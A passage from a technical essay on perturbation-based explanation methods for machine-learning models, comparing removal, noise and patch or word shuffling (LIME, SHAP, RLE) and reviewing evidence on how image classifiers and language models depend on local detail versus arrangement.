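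Even the −0.3 depends on how the regression is fitted. In every order, exactly two of the three pairs are adjacent, so adding 0.1 to all three coefficients and lowering the intercept by 0.2 would not change the predictions. A sparse penalty favours as many zeros as possible, giving −0.3 for not–good and 0 for the other pairs. A light ridge penalty would give about −0.2 for not–good and +0.1 for each of the others. Without an intercept, as in RLE's published formula, an unpenalised fit gives +0.05 for not–good and +0.35 for each of the others. The predictions are the same in all three cases, but a user who saw only the last set of coefficients would conclude that putting "not" next to "good" slightly raises the score.

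Averaging the pairs into one number per word creates another problem. With the sparse solution, "not" and "good" both get an attribution of −0.15, even though "good" is the only word that ever raises the score.

#### Testing each surrogate on the other neighbourhood

The next table gives the $R^2$ of each surrogate on both sets of copies, weighting every copy equally. The second row is an ordinary regression on the removals, which is what LIME would produce with a very wide kernel. Its three coefficients equal the Shapley values, but its intercept is higher.

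| Surrogate | Eight removals | Six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.18 | −2.00 |
| Ordinary regression on removals | 0.59 | −0.78 |
| Undirected pairs | −1.68 | 0.25 |
| Directed pairs | −1.27 | 1.00 |

Every surrogate is worse than a constant guess on the neighbourhood it wasn't fitted to. This includes the directed pairs, which fit the six orders perfectly but don't capture the drop in score from 0.7 to 0.2 when "good" is removed from a sentence without "not". The theorem doesn't guarantee a failure on these neighbourhoods, but here the surrogates fail in both directions.

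The Shapley surrogate fits its own neighbourhood worse than the ordinary regression does because it has to be exact on the full sentence and on the three blanks. Requiring an exact match on the original can therefore reduce local fidelity across all the copies.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) used LIME to explain how a neural network scored the sentiment of two sentences. Both explanations were locally accurate, but "not" had a positive influence in only one of them. A reader who saw that explanation could wrongly expect "not" to have a positive influence in the other sentence too. The problem, which *Anchors* calls unclear coverage, is that a linear explanation doesn't indicate how far from the original sentence it still applies.

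### What a faithful explanation can leave open

High local fidelity doesn't guarantee that an explanation reveals much about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of an "explanation" that just repeats the model's output, which makes it perfectly faithful but useless.

They instead ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with every model in some class that makes the same prediction for this input, then keep only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels (the Rademacher complexity).

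Suppose a third model starts at 0.2, adds 0.2 for "good" and subtracts 0.3 for "not", with no interaction between the words. Like the original model, it gives "not good film" a score of 0.1, and its Shapley values are the same. But it gives "good film" 0.4, where the original model gives 0.7. Someone who knew only the prediction and the attributions couldn't tell which score to expect for "good film".

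Günther and colleagues proved that this ambiguity can be severe. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because such a model can have any slope at one point and behave in any way a short distance away. SHAP values depend on much more of the input space, but they are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values for one input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can match all of these outputs and still fit any finite sample of other points.

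Both kinds of explanation become informative when the model is simpler. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes are bounded and change slowly, and SHAP is informative if the trees have limited depth. Developers can also provide more information with the explanation, such as a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a given distance of the input.

These results concern classes of models, so they don't show that a particular explanation of a particular network is worthless. They also address only whether an explanation reveals anything, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring how much to future work. A defender of LIME could reply that an explanation is only meant to account for one decision, and that a true statement about how the score responded to 1,000 altered copies has some value even if nothing else about the model follows from it. Günther and colleagues reject this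 reply, arguing that all practical methods probe the model away from the original input, so their explanations should reveal something about its behaviour there. The reply seems fair for debugging, where the developer can run more tests, but much weaker for a rejected loan applicant who receives one explanation and can't query the model.

The proofs don't cover methods that rearrange parts of the input, but switching to weak perturbation is unlikely to avoid the problem. Its attributions are also a few averages over altered copies of the input, and a sufficiently flexible model could match those averages while behaving differently elsewhere.

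### What a shuffle can reveal

A pure shuffle never changes the score of a model that ignores arrangement entirely. Weak perturbation would therefore have nothing to measure if its premise were taken to its limit. Borisov and Kasneci don't discuss this consequence, but it follows from the definitions.

A surrogate with an intercept would fit the identical scores perfectly with every coefficient at zero, but the explanation wouldn't identify any important parts of the input.

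Without the 0.6 penalty, word order doesn't affect the example model's score. The model gives all six orders of "not good film" a score of 0.7, although one word accounts for the whole 0.5 above the starting score. Removing words reveals that word's contribution, with Shapley values of 0.5, 0 and 0.

If a shuffling method does return attributions, the variation behind them has to come from at least one of three sources:

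- **Lost parts.** If the method draws parts with replacement, as RLE does, some copies lack parts of the original.
- **Arrangement.** The model's output depends on where the parts are.
- **New edges.** Cutting and reassembling an image creates seams that weren't in the original. BagNets, which add up the evidence from small regions of an image, ignore how those regions are arranged, but a region that straddles a seam contains new local detail.

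Losing parts of the input can by itself produce a plausible explanation that is partly wrong. If we remove the penalty from the model and fill each of the three places with a randomly drawn word, we get 27 equally likely copies. Eight of them lack "good" and score 0.2 instead of 0.7. An ordinary regression on undirected pairs then gives +0.29 to each pair that contains "good" and −0.08 to not–film. Averaging these by word gives +0.29 for "good" and +0.10 for each of the others. The ranking is right, but "not" and "film" each get about a third of the attribution of "good", although the model ignores them.

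Most real models are somewhere between these extremes. If a model depends mostly on local detail and slightly on arrangement, a pure shuffle measures only its dependence on arrangement. The attributions may be accurate, but they describe a minor influence on the prediction, and a colour scale that shows the largest value at full intensity would hide how minor it is. The film-review classifier that Hill and colleagues tested may be such a model, since its output barely changed when they reordered sentences.

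If the model's output depends heavily on arrangement, shuffling produces a large effect, but most of the shuffled copies may get very different scores from the original. In the example, swapping any two neighbouring words raises the score from 0.1 to 0.7. This is the smallest possible rearrangement and it already changes the prediction, so no neighbourhood of rearranged copies is local in the sense of having similar outputs. Noise is easier to control, because a user can keep shrinking it until a smooth model looks almost linear. Removal, like rearrangement, has a smallest step, which may be too large to keep the outputs similar.

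A pure shuffle provides less information when the premise behind weak perturbation holds well, but as the premise weakens, shuffling takes the model further from the prediction that needs explaining. Weak perturbation should therefore be most useful for models that depend moderately on arrangement, or for users who specifically want to know about arrangement.

### Which question the user is asking

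Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that faithfulness has no single correct test. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of attributions doesn't specify what the claim is or which altered inputs it covers. Different criteria settle these two points differently and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The user therefore has to justify the choice of criterion by what the explanation is for.

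The main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that replaces the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, one group of related features at a time, and reports the groups that contribute most to the difference in score. This is removal with a carefully chosen baseline, and it suits the question of why this application did worse than a successful one. Adding small amounts of noise would address a different question, and rearranging the columns would not be useful here.

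The same reasoning gives each kind of perturbation a use:

| Perturbation | Question it answers | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a little noise | How steeply does the score respond to small changes in this feature? | Continuous measurements, where small changes are realistic |
| Removing parts | How much did this part's content contribute, compared with the baseline and with everything else in place? | Finding the evidence behind a prediction, including evidence that shouldn't count, such as the background of a photograph |
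| Rearranging every part exactly once | Does the score depend on where the parts are, and which placements change it? | Checking whether a model handles negation, word order or spatial layout |
| Rearranging with replacement | A mixture of the previous two | A rough ranking of parts when no baseline value is acceptable |

Removal is normally the right place to start when explaining why a classifier labelled a photograph "basketball". Checking whether a sentiment model correctly handles "not good" needs rearrangement, ideally with a surrogate that records direction.

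A user can quickly find out which situation applies by shuffling the parts a few dozen times, using each part once per shuffle, and comparing the spread of the scores with the spread from removing random parts. If shuffling barely changes the scores, fitting attributions to them is not worthwhile. If it changes them a lot, the removal attributions hold only for the original arrangement, and a method that scores position separately is worth the extra computation. For images, the seams between the shuffled pieces may be causing the change, which the user can check by, for example, cutting the picture along a different grid.

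Every explanation should come with the kind of perturbation, the baseline value if there is one, and the surrogate's fit on copies it wasn't trained on. Borisov and Kasneci's quantitative comparison doesn't provide this fit for RLE. It measures what happens when superpixels are removed from an image, which tests whether RLE ranks regions usefully for removal, but not whether its surrogate matches the model on the rearranged copies that produced the explanation.

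## How far image classifiers depend on local detail

The case for weak perturbation assumes that deep networks depend more on local detail than on global structure. For images, whether this is true depends mostly on the size of the patches. Most classifiers can still recognise a photograph after someone cuts it into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffles the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, which is close to the finest that RLE can use, some modern networks still can, but a ResNet-50 with basic training fails on most of the same photographs. ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Borisov and Kasneci used a ResNet-50 for all their image experiments.

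### Classifiers that ignore arrangement

Some of the best early evidence that image classifiers depend on local detail came from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They built classifiers, called BagNets, that can't use global structure. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace many of the 3 by 3 filters, so each of its final features depends on a window only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores every window for every class and averages the scores, so a window's position in the image makes no difference.

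On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BagNets with 33-pixel windows had the correct class among their top five predictions for 87.6% of the photographs. With 17-pixel windows the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a network from 2012. Before deep learning, classifiers that ignored arrangement had reached 75% at most. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

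This shows that local detail is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but an ordinary network may well use the whole image. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested ordinary networks on photographs scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with roughly the same local features in different places. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these images very hard to recognise. But the algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so the result can't be checked on the kind of network that RLE explained.

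In another test, which did include ResNets, Brendel and Bethge filled about a quarter of an image's patches with their mean colour, first one patch at a time and then all together. If a network adds up local evidence, the combined change in its score equals the sum of the separate changes. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so the premise that networks add up local evidence was already weaker for the better networks of 2019.

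The 87.6% does not show that 33-pixel patches are large enough for RLE, because BagNet's windows overlap. A feature that one window cuts in half can lie whole inside the next, whereas a grid cuts the picture along fixed lines. Of all the 33-pixel windows in a 224-pixel image, 44% lie inside a single patch of a 3 by 3 grid, but only 3% lie inside a single patch of a 6 by 6 grid. In a 7 by 7 grid the patches are 32 pixels wide, so every window crosses a boundary between patches, and shuffling the patches would change the local detail that even a BagNet uses.

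### The texture-bias experiment

Also in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment that convinced many researchers that convolutional networks depend on texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the visual style of another, to make images such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. If networks mainly use texture, shuffling should reduce their accuracy only slightly, because it leaves most of the texture intact.

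Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise several objections to this experiment:

- The supposed texture also included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that chose the "texture" class may have used those instead.
- Style transfer covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the classes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

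They also argue that a forced choice between conflicting cues measures which cue stands out more, and that a network may depend heavily on a different cue in ordinary photographs. This objection matters most for weak perturbation. The premise concerns what happens when the parts are rearranged but their content stays the same, which an image of an aeroplane with a clock's texture can't test.

### The studies that RLE cites

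Borisov and Kasneci cite neither BagNets nor the texture-bias experiment. When they extend the premise to deep networks in general, they cite two papers about images.

*Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2019) limits the claim about local details to fine-grained recognition, such as telling bird species apart. Borisov and Kasneci repeat it in almost the same words for image recognition as a whole. That is a much broader claim, since a bicycle and a teapot differ in more than their details.

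The method also uses shuffling differently. Chen and colleagues train a network on both intact and shuffled images, then test it only on intact ones. Their shuffle is fairly gentle. At the best setting, each patch moves fewer than four places along its row or column of a 7 by 7 grid, and the patches are 64 pixels wide because the images are larger than RLE's. The training also discourages the network from learning the visual noise that shuffling creates, and teaches it to predict each patch's original position. This prediction task teaches the network about global structure, which suggests that global structure matters.

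On bird photographs, the full method raised accuracy from 85.5% to 87.8%. Maaz, Rasheed and Gaddam (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, found a smaller gain with the same method, from 86.36% to 87.41%. But when Chen and colleagues trained only on shuffled bird photographs, accuracy on intact ones was 84.1%, lower than with no shuffling. They attribute this to the lack of global context in the training images. For aircraft, adding shuffled images without the two further components slightly reduced accuracy, from 90.3% to 89.9%, and the full method worked best with a grid of only 2 by 2.

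The 84.1% is also some evidence for the premise. A network that had never trained on an intact bird from this dataset did almost as well as one that had, so local detail must be nearly sufficient for telling bird species apart. However, the network had already trained on ImageNet, and the gentle shuffle kept some of the layout. Neither these results nor later work of the same kind shows how an ordinary classifier responds to a shuffled image. For example, *Interpretable Attention Guided Network for Fine-grained Visual Classification* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) shuffles images at several scales during training but tests on unshuffled images.

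The other citation, *Shuffle Transformer* (Huang, Ben and colleagues, 2021), is weaker. It introduces a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. To save computing time, some vision transformers do this only within small windows, which cuts each window off from the rest of the image. Shuffle Transformer rearranges information inside the network so that it can pass between windows. *Hierarchical Information Flow for Generalized Efficient Image Restoration* (2024) describes this shuffle as a way to gather information from distant pixels or tokens.

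Shuffle Transformer presents connections between windows as key to a better network, so it is closer to evidence that networks need global structure than to a test of whether they can manage without it. It seems to share little with RLE beyond the word "shuffle".

### Removing shape, texture and colour separately

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence more directly. They took intact photographs, suppressed one kind of information at a time, and recorded how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, bird and oven, and gave every network five versions of each:

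- the original
- a shuffled 3 by 3 grid, to disrupt global shape
- a shuffled 6 by 6 grid, to disrupt local shape as well
- a version with the fine texture smoothed away but most of the edges kept
- a greyscale version

Twenty people did the same task. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then chose one of 16 written category names or "not clear". The written names avoided the problem with the silhouettes. No participant saw more than one version of a photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled dog from having just seen it whole.

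The table shows accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
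| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 43.7 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The last four rows are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional. CLIP learned by matching 400 million images to their captions.

The 6 by 6 shuffle reduced accuracy the most for every network and for the human participants. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, but only 28% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and depend mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They suggest that the texture-bias experiment may have detected this dependence, since its textures contained pieces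 of outline.

The comparison between shape and texture isn't quite fair, because the alterations weren't equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have made texture look more important. They acknowledge that their methods reduce each feature without eliminating it.

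This objection doesn't affect the shuffling results, which are the ones that matter for weak perturbation. They show that whether the premise is true depends on the patch size. In a 224-pixel image, the patches of a 3 by 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide. The basic ResNet-50 keeps most of its accuracy when these are shuffled, so it depends more on what is inside them than on how they fit together. At 37 pixels, the reverse is true. Much of the information this network uses seems to lie in contours that fit inside the larger patches but not the smaller ones.

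Some of the figures depend on Burgert and colleagues' scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. Counting the network's top choice instead raises the 28% to 36%. On the other hand, a ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with great confidence. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 24% of its accuracy after the 6 by 6 shuffle, compared with 62% after smoothing.

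Classes differed widely around the average. Corn, zebra, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. This makes sense, since a piece of a stone wall still looks like a stone wall wherever it is moved. Weak perturbation could therefore work well for a photograph of guacamole but badly for one of a teapot, even with the same network.

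### What this means for RLE's grids

RLE's limit of 36 to 49 patches means a grid of 6 by 6 to 7 by 7. Burgert and colleagues didn't report results for a 7 by 7 grid, but they tested 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids in a separate experiment on the seams that shuffling creates. They copied the seams from a shuffled image, as lines two pixels wide, and laid them over the original photograph. This adds the artificial edges without moving any patches. The next table combines the results of both experiments, again as percentages of the original accuracy.

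| Grid | Patch width | Basic ResNet-50, shuffled | Basic ResNet-50, seams only | Modern ResNet-50, shuffled | Modern ResNet-50, seams only | ConvNeXtV2, shuffled | ConvNeXtV2, seams only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 112 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| 3 by 3 | 75 | 83 | | 94 | | 95 | |
| 4 by 4 | 56 | 55 | 81 | 84 | 87 | 86 | 96 |
| 6 by 6 | 37 | 28 | | 62 | | 65 | |
| 8 by 8 | 28 | 7 | 54 | 34 | 55 | 35 | 91 |

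With a 7 by 7 grid, the basic ResNet-50 would presumably keep between 7% and 28% of its accuracy. Random guessing among 16 categories would be right about 6% of the time. Calling this kind of change "weak" is misleading for such a network.

The results for the seams are also a problem for RLE. Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that artificial edges can't account for the whole loss, but the edges could account for much of it in both ResNets. In the 8 by 8 grid, the lines cover about 12% of the pixels. With the lines alone, the basic ResNet-50 loses 46 percentage points, about half of what it loses from shuffling, and the modern one loses 45, compared with 66 from shuffling. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so not all of this loss comes from the new edges. ConvNeXtV2 loses only 9 points to the lines.

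The seams can distort RLE's scores for pairs of patches. If a patch of bright sky lands beside a patch of dark floor, the hard edge between them is local detail that was not in the photograph, and the ResNet may respond to it. RLE would then assign that response to the pair "sky, floor". A user would naturally take the score as evidence about how the network relates sky to floor, when it may only measure the effect of the edge.

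It is uncertain how seriously this affects the published RLE explanations. Borisov and Kasneci used the pre-trained ResNet-50 from torchvision, but they don't say which version. That software library has offered the model with either basic or modern training, which at 6 by 6 could be the difference between 28% and 62%. The damage also depends on how RLE makes its copies. It would be far smaller than in these experiments if RLE replaces one patch at a time, and probably greater if it redraws every position.

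A large loss of accuracy doesn't make an explanation worthless. Explanation methods rely on changes in the score, and LIME's copies, with half of the superpixels blanked out, may be just as hard to recognise as shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues didn't test removal, so their results don't show that it is gentler than shuffling, but they do undermine the argument that shuffling is gentle because it preserves what the network uses.

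### Transformers and training methods

Vision transformers generally lose less accuracy from shuffling than convolutional networks do, but training seems to matter at least as much as architecture. In Burgert and colleagues' results, the plain vision transformer (ViT) kept 64% of its accuracy at 6 by 6, about the same as the ResNet-50 with modern training.

In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison between Swin, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network of similar size and accuracy. They tested both on ImageNet photographs shuffled at several grid sizes. They then retrained both with Patch Mixing, which pastes patches from one training image into another and adjusts the label in proportion. The retrained ConvNeXt was about as robust to shuffling as the original Swin, and its advantage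 over the ordinary ConvNeXt grew as the grid became finer.

The smaller ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 82.1% on intact photographs with or without Patch Mixing. Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can therefore depend on arrangement to very different degrees, and a user can't tell them apart by the usual benchmark score.

Patch Mixing also suggests one reason other modern networks are robust. Many current training methods cut rectangles out of images or paste in pieces of other images, which exposes networks to hard edges and misplaced content. The modern ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' experiment was trained this way, and they note that similarities between the training and the test may have affected their results. If so, a network could score high after shuffling partly because it has learned to tolerate cut-up images, rather than because it ignores arrangement in whole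 ones.

A model that can classify shuffled images may still use the arrangement of parts in an intact one. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests the ability to use arrangement with pairs of images that show different objects but are made from the same patches in a different order, so a model can only tell the objects apart by how the patches fit together. The best models were vision transformers trained without labels or by matching images to text, including DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2. Networks of similar accuracy trained only on class labels did worse.

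Models trained on images and text can probably recognise an object from its parts when the arrangement is useless and from the arrangement when the parts are useless, as people can. CLIP's result after the 6 by 6 shuffle was nearly the same as the human one, and the anagram results for its close relatives make it likely that such models also use global structure. Neither test shows how much weight a model gives to arrangement in an ordinary photograph, where both kinds of evidence agree.

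### Networks trained on shuffled images

Some studies report that shuffling patches of an image barely reduces accuracy, even when the patches are very small, but they first retrain the network on shuffled images. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, for example, reports 82.0% accuracy at telling three image collections apart when the images were intact, and almost the same accuracy when 16-pixel patches were shuffled. Shuffling individual pixels reduced accuracy to 58.5% when all images had the same random order and 52.2% when each had a different one, still above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

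*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also tested classifiers on images with shuffled patches, using ResNet-50s that identify which AI model generated a picture. After training on images shuffled the same way, they reached 99.43% accuracy with 32-pixel patches and 92.49% with 8-pixel patches.

These numbers do not support RLE. Retraining measures how much information the patches contain, but an explanation of an existing classifier depends on how that classifier responds to shuffled images without having trained on any. The basic ResNet-50 in Burgert and colleagues' experiment had the same architecture as the networks that reached 99.43%, yet it kept only 28% of its accuracy with slightly larger patches. The tasks are also very different. An image generator or a photo collection can leave small traces everywhere in a picture, such as a typical texture or colour balance,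 so almost any patch helps to identify the source, whereas a patch of lawn is little help in telling whether the animal on it is a dog or a cat.

### Medical and satellite images

Networks for other kinds of images depend on arrangement less. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests with ResNet-50s trained on five medical datasets and five satellite or aerial ones. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images counts as 1:

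$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Shuffling reduced accuracy less for medical and satellite images than for everyday photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which is plausible for stained tissue and skin lesions. Texture mattered moderately for tissue slides and blood cells, but little for retinas and skin. The satellite networks depended heavily on texture and also on colour. Many of their classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeating patterns without a characteristic outline.

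The premise of weak perturbation is therefore more plausible for a satellite image of fields than for a photograph of a basketball. The medical results need more caution, because some of the networks performed poorly. Average accuracy across classes was 44% for the retina network and 54% for the skin lesion network. A network that has learned little about a disease may look robust to shuffling because it never learned the structures that shuffling destroys.

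Pre-training changes the results too. Satellite-image networks pre-trained on ImageNet lost up to 7% more accuracy from shuffling than those trained from scratch, and up to 20% less from the removal of texture or colour. Results for networks trained from scratch may therefore not apply to the many specialised classifiers that start from an ImageNet network.

### Current vision-language models

Many people now analyse images with vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. A search found no 2026 studies of how accurately these models recognise shuffled photographs. The nearest work trains models to undo the shuffling. *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) used 118,000 photographs to train a model on this task. The model receives the pieces of a photograph cut into a 3 by 3 grid, in random order, and has to state where each one belongs.

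This suggests that some newer models are deliberately trained to learn how the parts of an image are arranged. It doesn't show whether the models could still name the object in a shuffled photograph, and it covers only the coarse grid that even the basic ResNet-50 mostly handles. The results for CLIP are a reason to expect current vision-language models to be fairly robust to shuffling at 6 by 6. But CLIP dates from 2021, and describing a scene or reading a chart requires using layout in ways that choosing among 16 categories doesn't. Shuffling a chart or a page of text would probably reduce accuracy far more than shuffling a picture of a dog.

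### How to check a classifier first

Because the results vary so much with the network, its training and the subject of the picture, anyone planning to use weak perturbation should test their own classifier first. Burgert and colleagues' method is easy to adapt:

1. Collect about 200 images of the kind that need explaining, and record the classifier's accuracy on them.
2. Shuffle each image on grids from 2 by 2 to 7 by 7, using every patch exactly once. Make about five random shuffles for each grid.
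3. For each grid, record the accuracy and the average score of the class that the classifier chose for the intact image. The score matters because it is what the attributions will explain, and it can fall a long way before the top choice changes.
4. Lay the seams from the shuffled images over the intact ones and measure the accuracy again. If the seams alone do much of the damage, the scores for pairs of patches will be hard to interpret.
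5. Repeat the test with the exact procedure that the explanation method uses, such as drawing patches with replacement.
6. Blank out a random half of the patches on the same grids, to see whether removal does more or less damage than shuffling.

Steps 1 to 3 take about 6,000 runs of the model, slightly more than the 5,000 that Borisov and Kasneci used to explain one image. With 200 images, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a network that keeps 28% of its accuracy from one that keeps 62%.

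There is no established cut-off for how much accuracy a classifier should keep. A reasonable approach is to choose the finest grid on which it still classifies most images correctly, then check whether the patches are small enough to be useful. The basic ResNet-50 performs well on a 3 by 3 grid, but nine patches are too coarse to separate a basketball from the hands holding it, and the network misclassifies most images on the finer grids that could. Removal is the better choice for such a network, unless step 6 shows that it does just as much damage. A 6 by 6 grid is much easier to defend for ConvNeXtV2 or CLIP.

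The results should be broken down by class where there are enough images, since an average could hide that the classifier still recognizes zebras after the shuffle but not teapots.

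## How far language models depend on word order

Language models usually need the letters inside each word to be intact, but how much they depend on word order varies by task. A classifier can often identify a positive film review from its words alone, but working out who did what to whom, or producing code that runs, depends on the order of the words.

### Character pairs and displacement

In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) directly tested the premise behind weak perturbation. They altered the text in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, and measured each alteration in two ways.

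They measured local structure by the overlap of character pairs, roughly the share of adjacent characters, counting spaces, that are still adjacent afterwards. The score is 1 if every pair is preserved.

For global structure, they used the average distance that characters move, as a fraction of the text's length:

$$\text{displacement} = \frac{1}{k^2} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl| p'(j) - p(j) \bigr|$$

Here $k$ is the number of characters, and $p(j)$ and $p'(j)$ are the positions of character $j$ before and after the perturbation. Reversing a text gives the maximum, 0.5, and randomly shuffling the characters of a long text gives about 0.33.

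The two measures can disagree sharply, as their example sentence shows:

| Text | Alteration | Character-pair overlap | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scholar is typesetting. | None | 1 | 0 |
| scholar typesetting is The. | Words shuffled | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| is typeThe schosetting lar. | Groups of word pieces shuffled | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | Neighbouring characters flipped | 0.32 | 0.04 |

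Shuffling the words moves the characters a long way but keeps most pairs. Flipping neighbouring characters does the opposite.

Clouâtre and colleagues used three kinds of shuffle, each on words, on subwords (the pieces into which a model splits words) and on characters:

- **Full shuffle** puts all the units in random order.
- **Phrase shuffle** cuts the text into chunks of random length and shuffles the chunks, which preserves the order inside each chunk.
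- **Neighbour flip** swaps a unit with the next one, with a chosen probability.

They varied the strength of these shuffles to make 50 versions of the test data, including the original. They trained several models on normal text and tested them on every version. Some of the models were pre-trained transformers, such as RoBERTa and BART, and others were convolutional and recurrent networks without pre-training.

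The loss of performance correlated closely with the loss of character pairs, but only weakly with how far characters moved. For example, RoBERTa got about the same GLUE score when the subwords were fully shuffled as when characters were flipped with a probability of 10%. Both alterations preserved similar numbers of character pairs, although shuffling the subwords moved characters much further.

The pattern was about as strong in models that read one character at a time. Those models have no vocabulary of longer pieces, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because scrambling letters produces words outside a model's vocabulary.

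The exception was a transformer without pre-training, which treated a text as an unordered collection of words. Shuffling words or subwords had no effect on it, apparently because the GLUE tasks provided too little data for it to learn to use position.

### What "local" means in this result

These findings support one part of the case for weak perturbation, which is that moving words is usually less harmful than breaking them up. RLE moves whole words, so it preserves nearly all the character pairs.

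However, "local" here means adjacent characters, not adjacent words, and the measure can hardly detect whether two words are still next to each other. A space separates them, so no pair of characters includes letters from both. When "scholar" and "is" move apart, the pair of "r" and a space remains as long as another word follows "scholar". In the example, the only pairs that change involve words that move to or from the ends of the sentence.

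Character-pair overlap is therefore close to 1 for almost any reordering of a long text's words, whether it is harmless or reverses the meaning. The strong correlation comes largely from comparing texts whose words are intact with texts whose words are broken. More than half of the altered versions (27 of 49) scrambled characters. The correlation provides little evidence about relations between words, such as whether "not" applies to "good", which RLE's pair scores are supposed to measure.

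Clouâtre and colleagues suggest that many GLUE tasks may be solvable from an unordered collection of words. This finding is partly about the GLUE tasks themselves, so it may not apply to a user's own task.

### Does the result hold in other languages?

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues repeated the study in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022), with three multilingual models, eight tasks and more than 120 languages. For most tasks, they trained the models on normal English text, then tested them on text in other languages, altered in 43 ways. The overall pattern was the same, with two exceptions.

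The relationship was weaker for languages written in Chinese characters. A single character can mean "water", so shuffling characters leaves that word intact, whereas shuffling the letters of the English word can give "rtawe". The size of the perturbed parts therefore matters for text as it does for images.

The other exception was PAWS-X, a task that involves deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Many of its sentence pairs use nearly the same words in a different order, so moving words reduced performance even when most character pairs stayed intact.

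The replication is narrower than the number of languages makes it look. Only one task, finding a sentence's translation, covers 122 languages, and the others cover between 3 and 15. Matching a sentence with its translation may require little more than recognising the main words.

### Earlier experiments on shuffled text

Interest in how far language models depend on word order grew around 2020, when several groups found that the models handled shuffled sentences surprisingly well. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) summarise work by Pham and colleagues, who tested models trained on normal text with shuffled sentences. The models were largely insensitive to word order when classifying sentiment or matching duplicate questions, but more sensitive when judging whether a sentence is grammatical and when answering some questions about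 whether one sentence follows from another.

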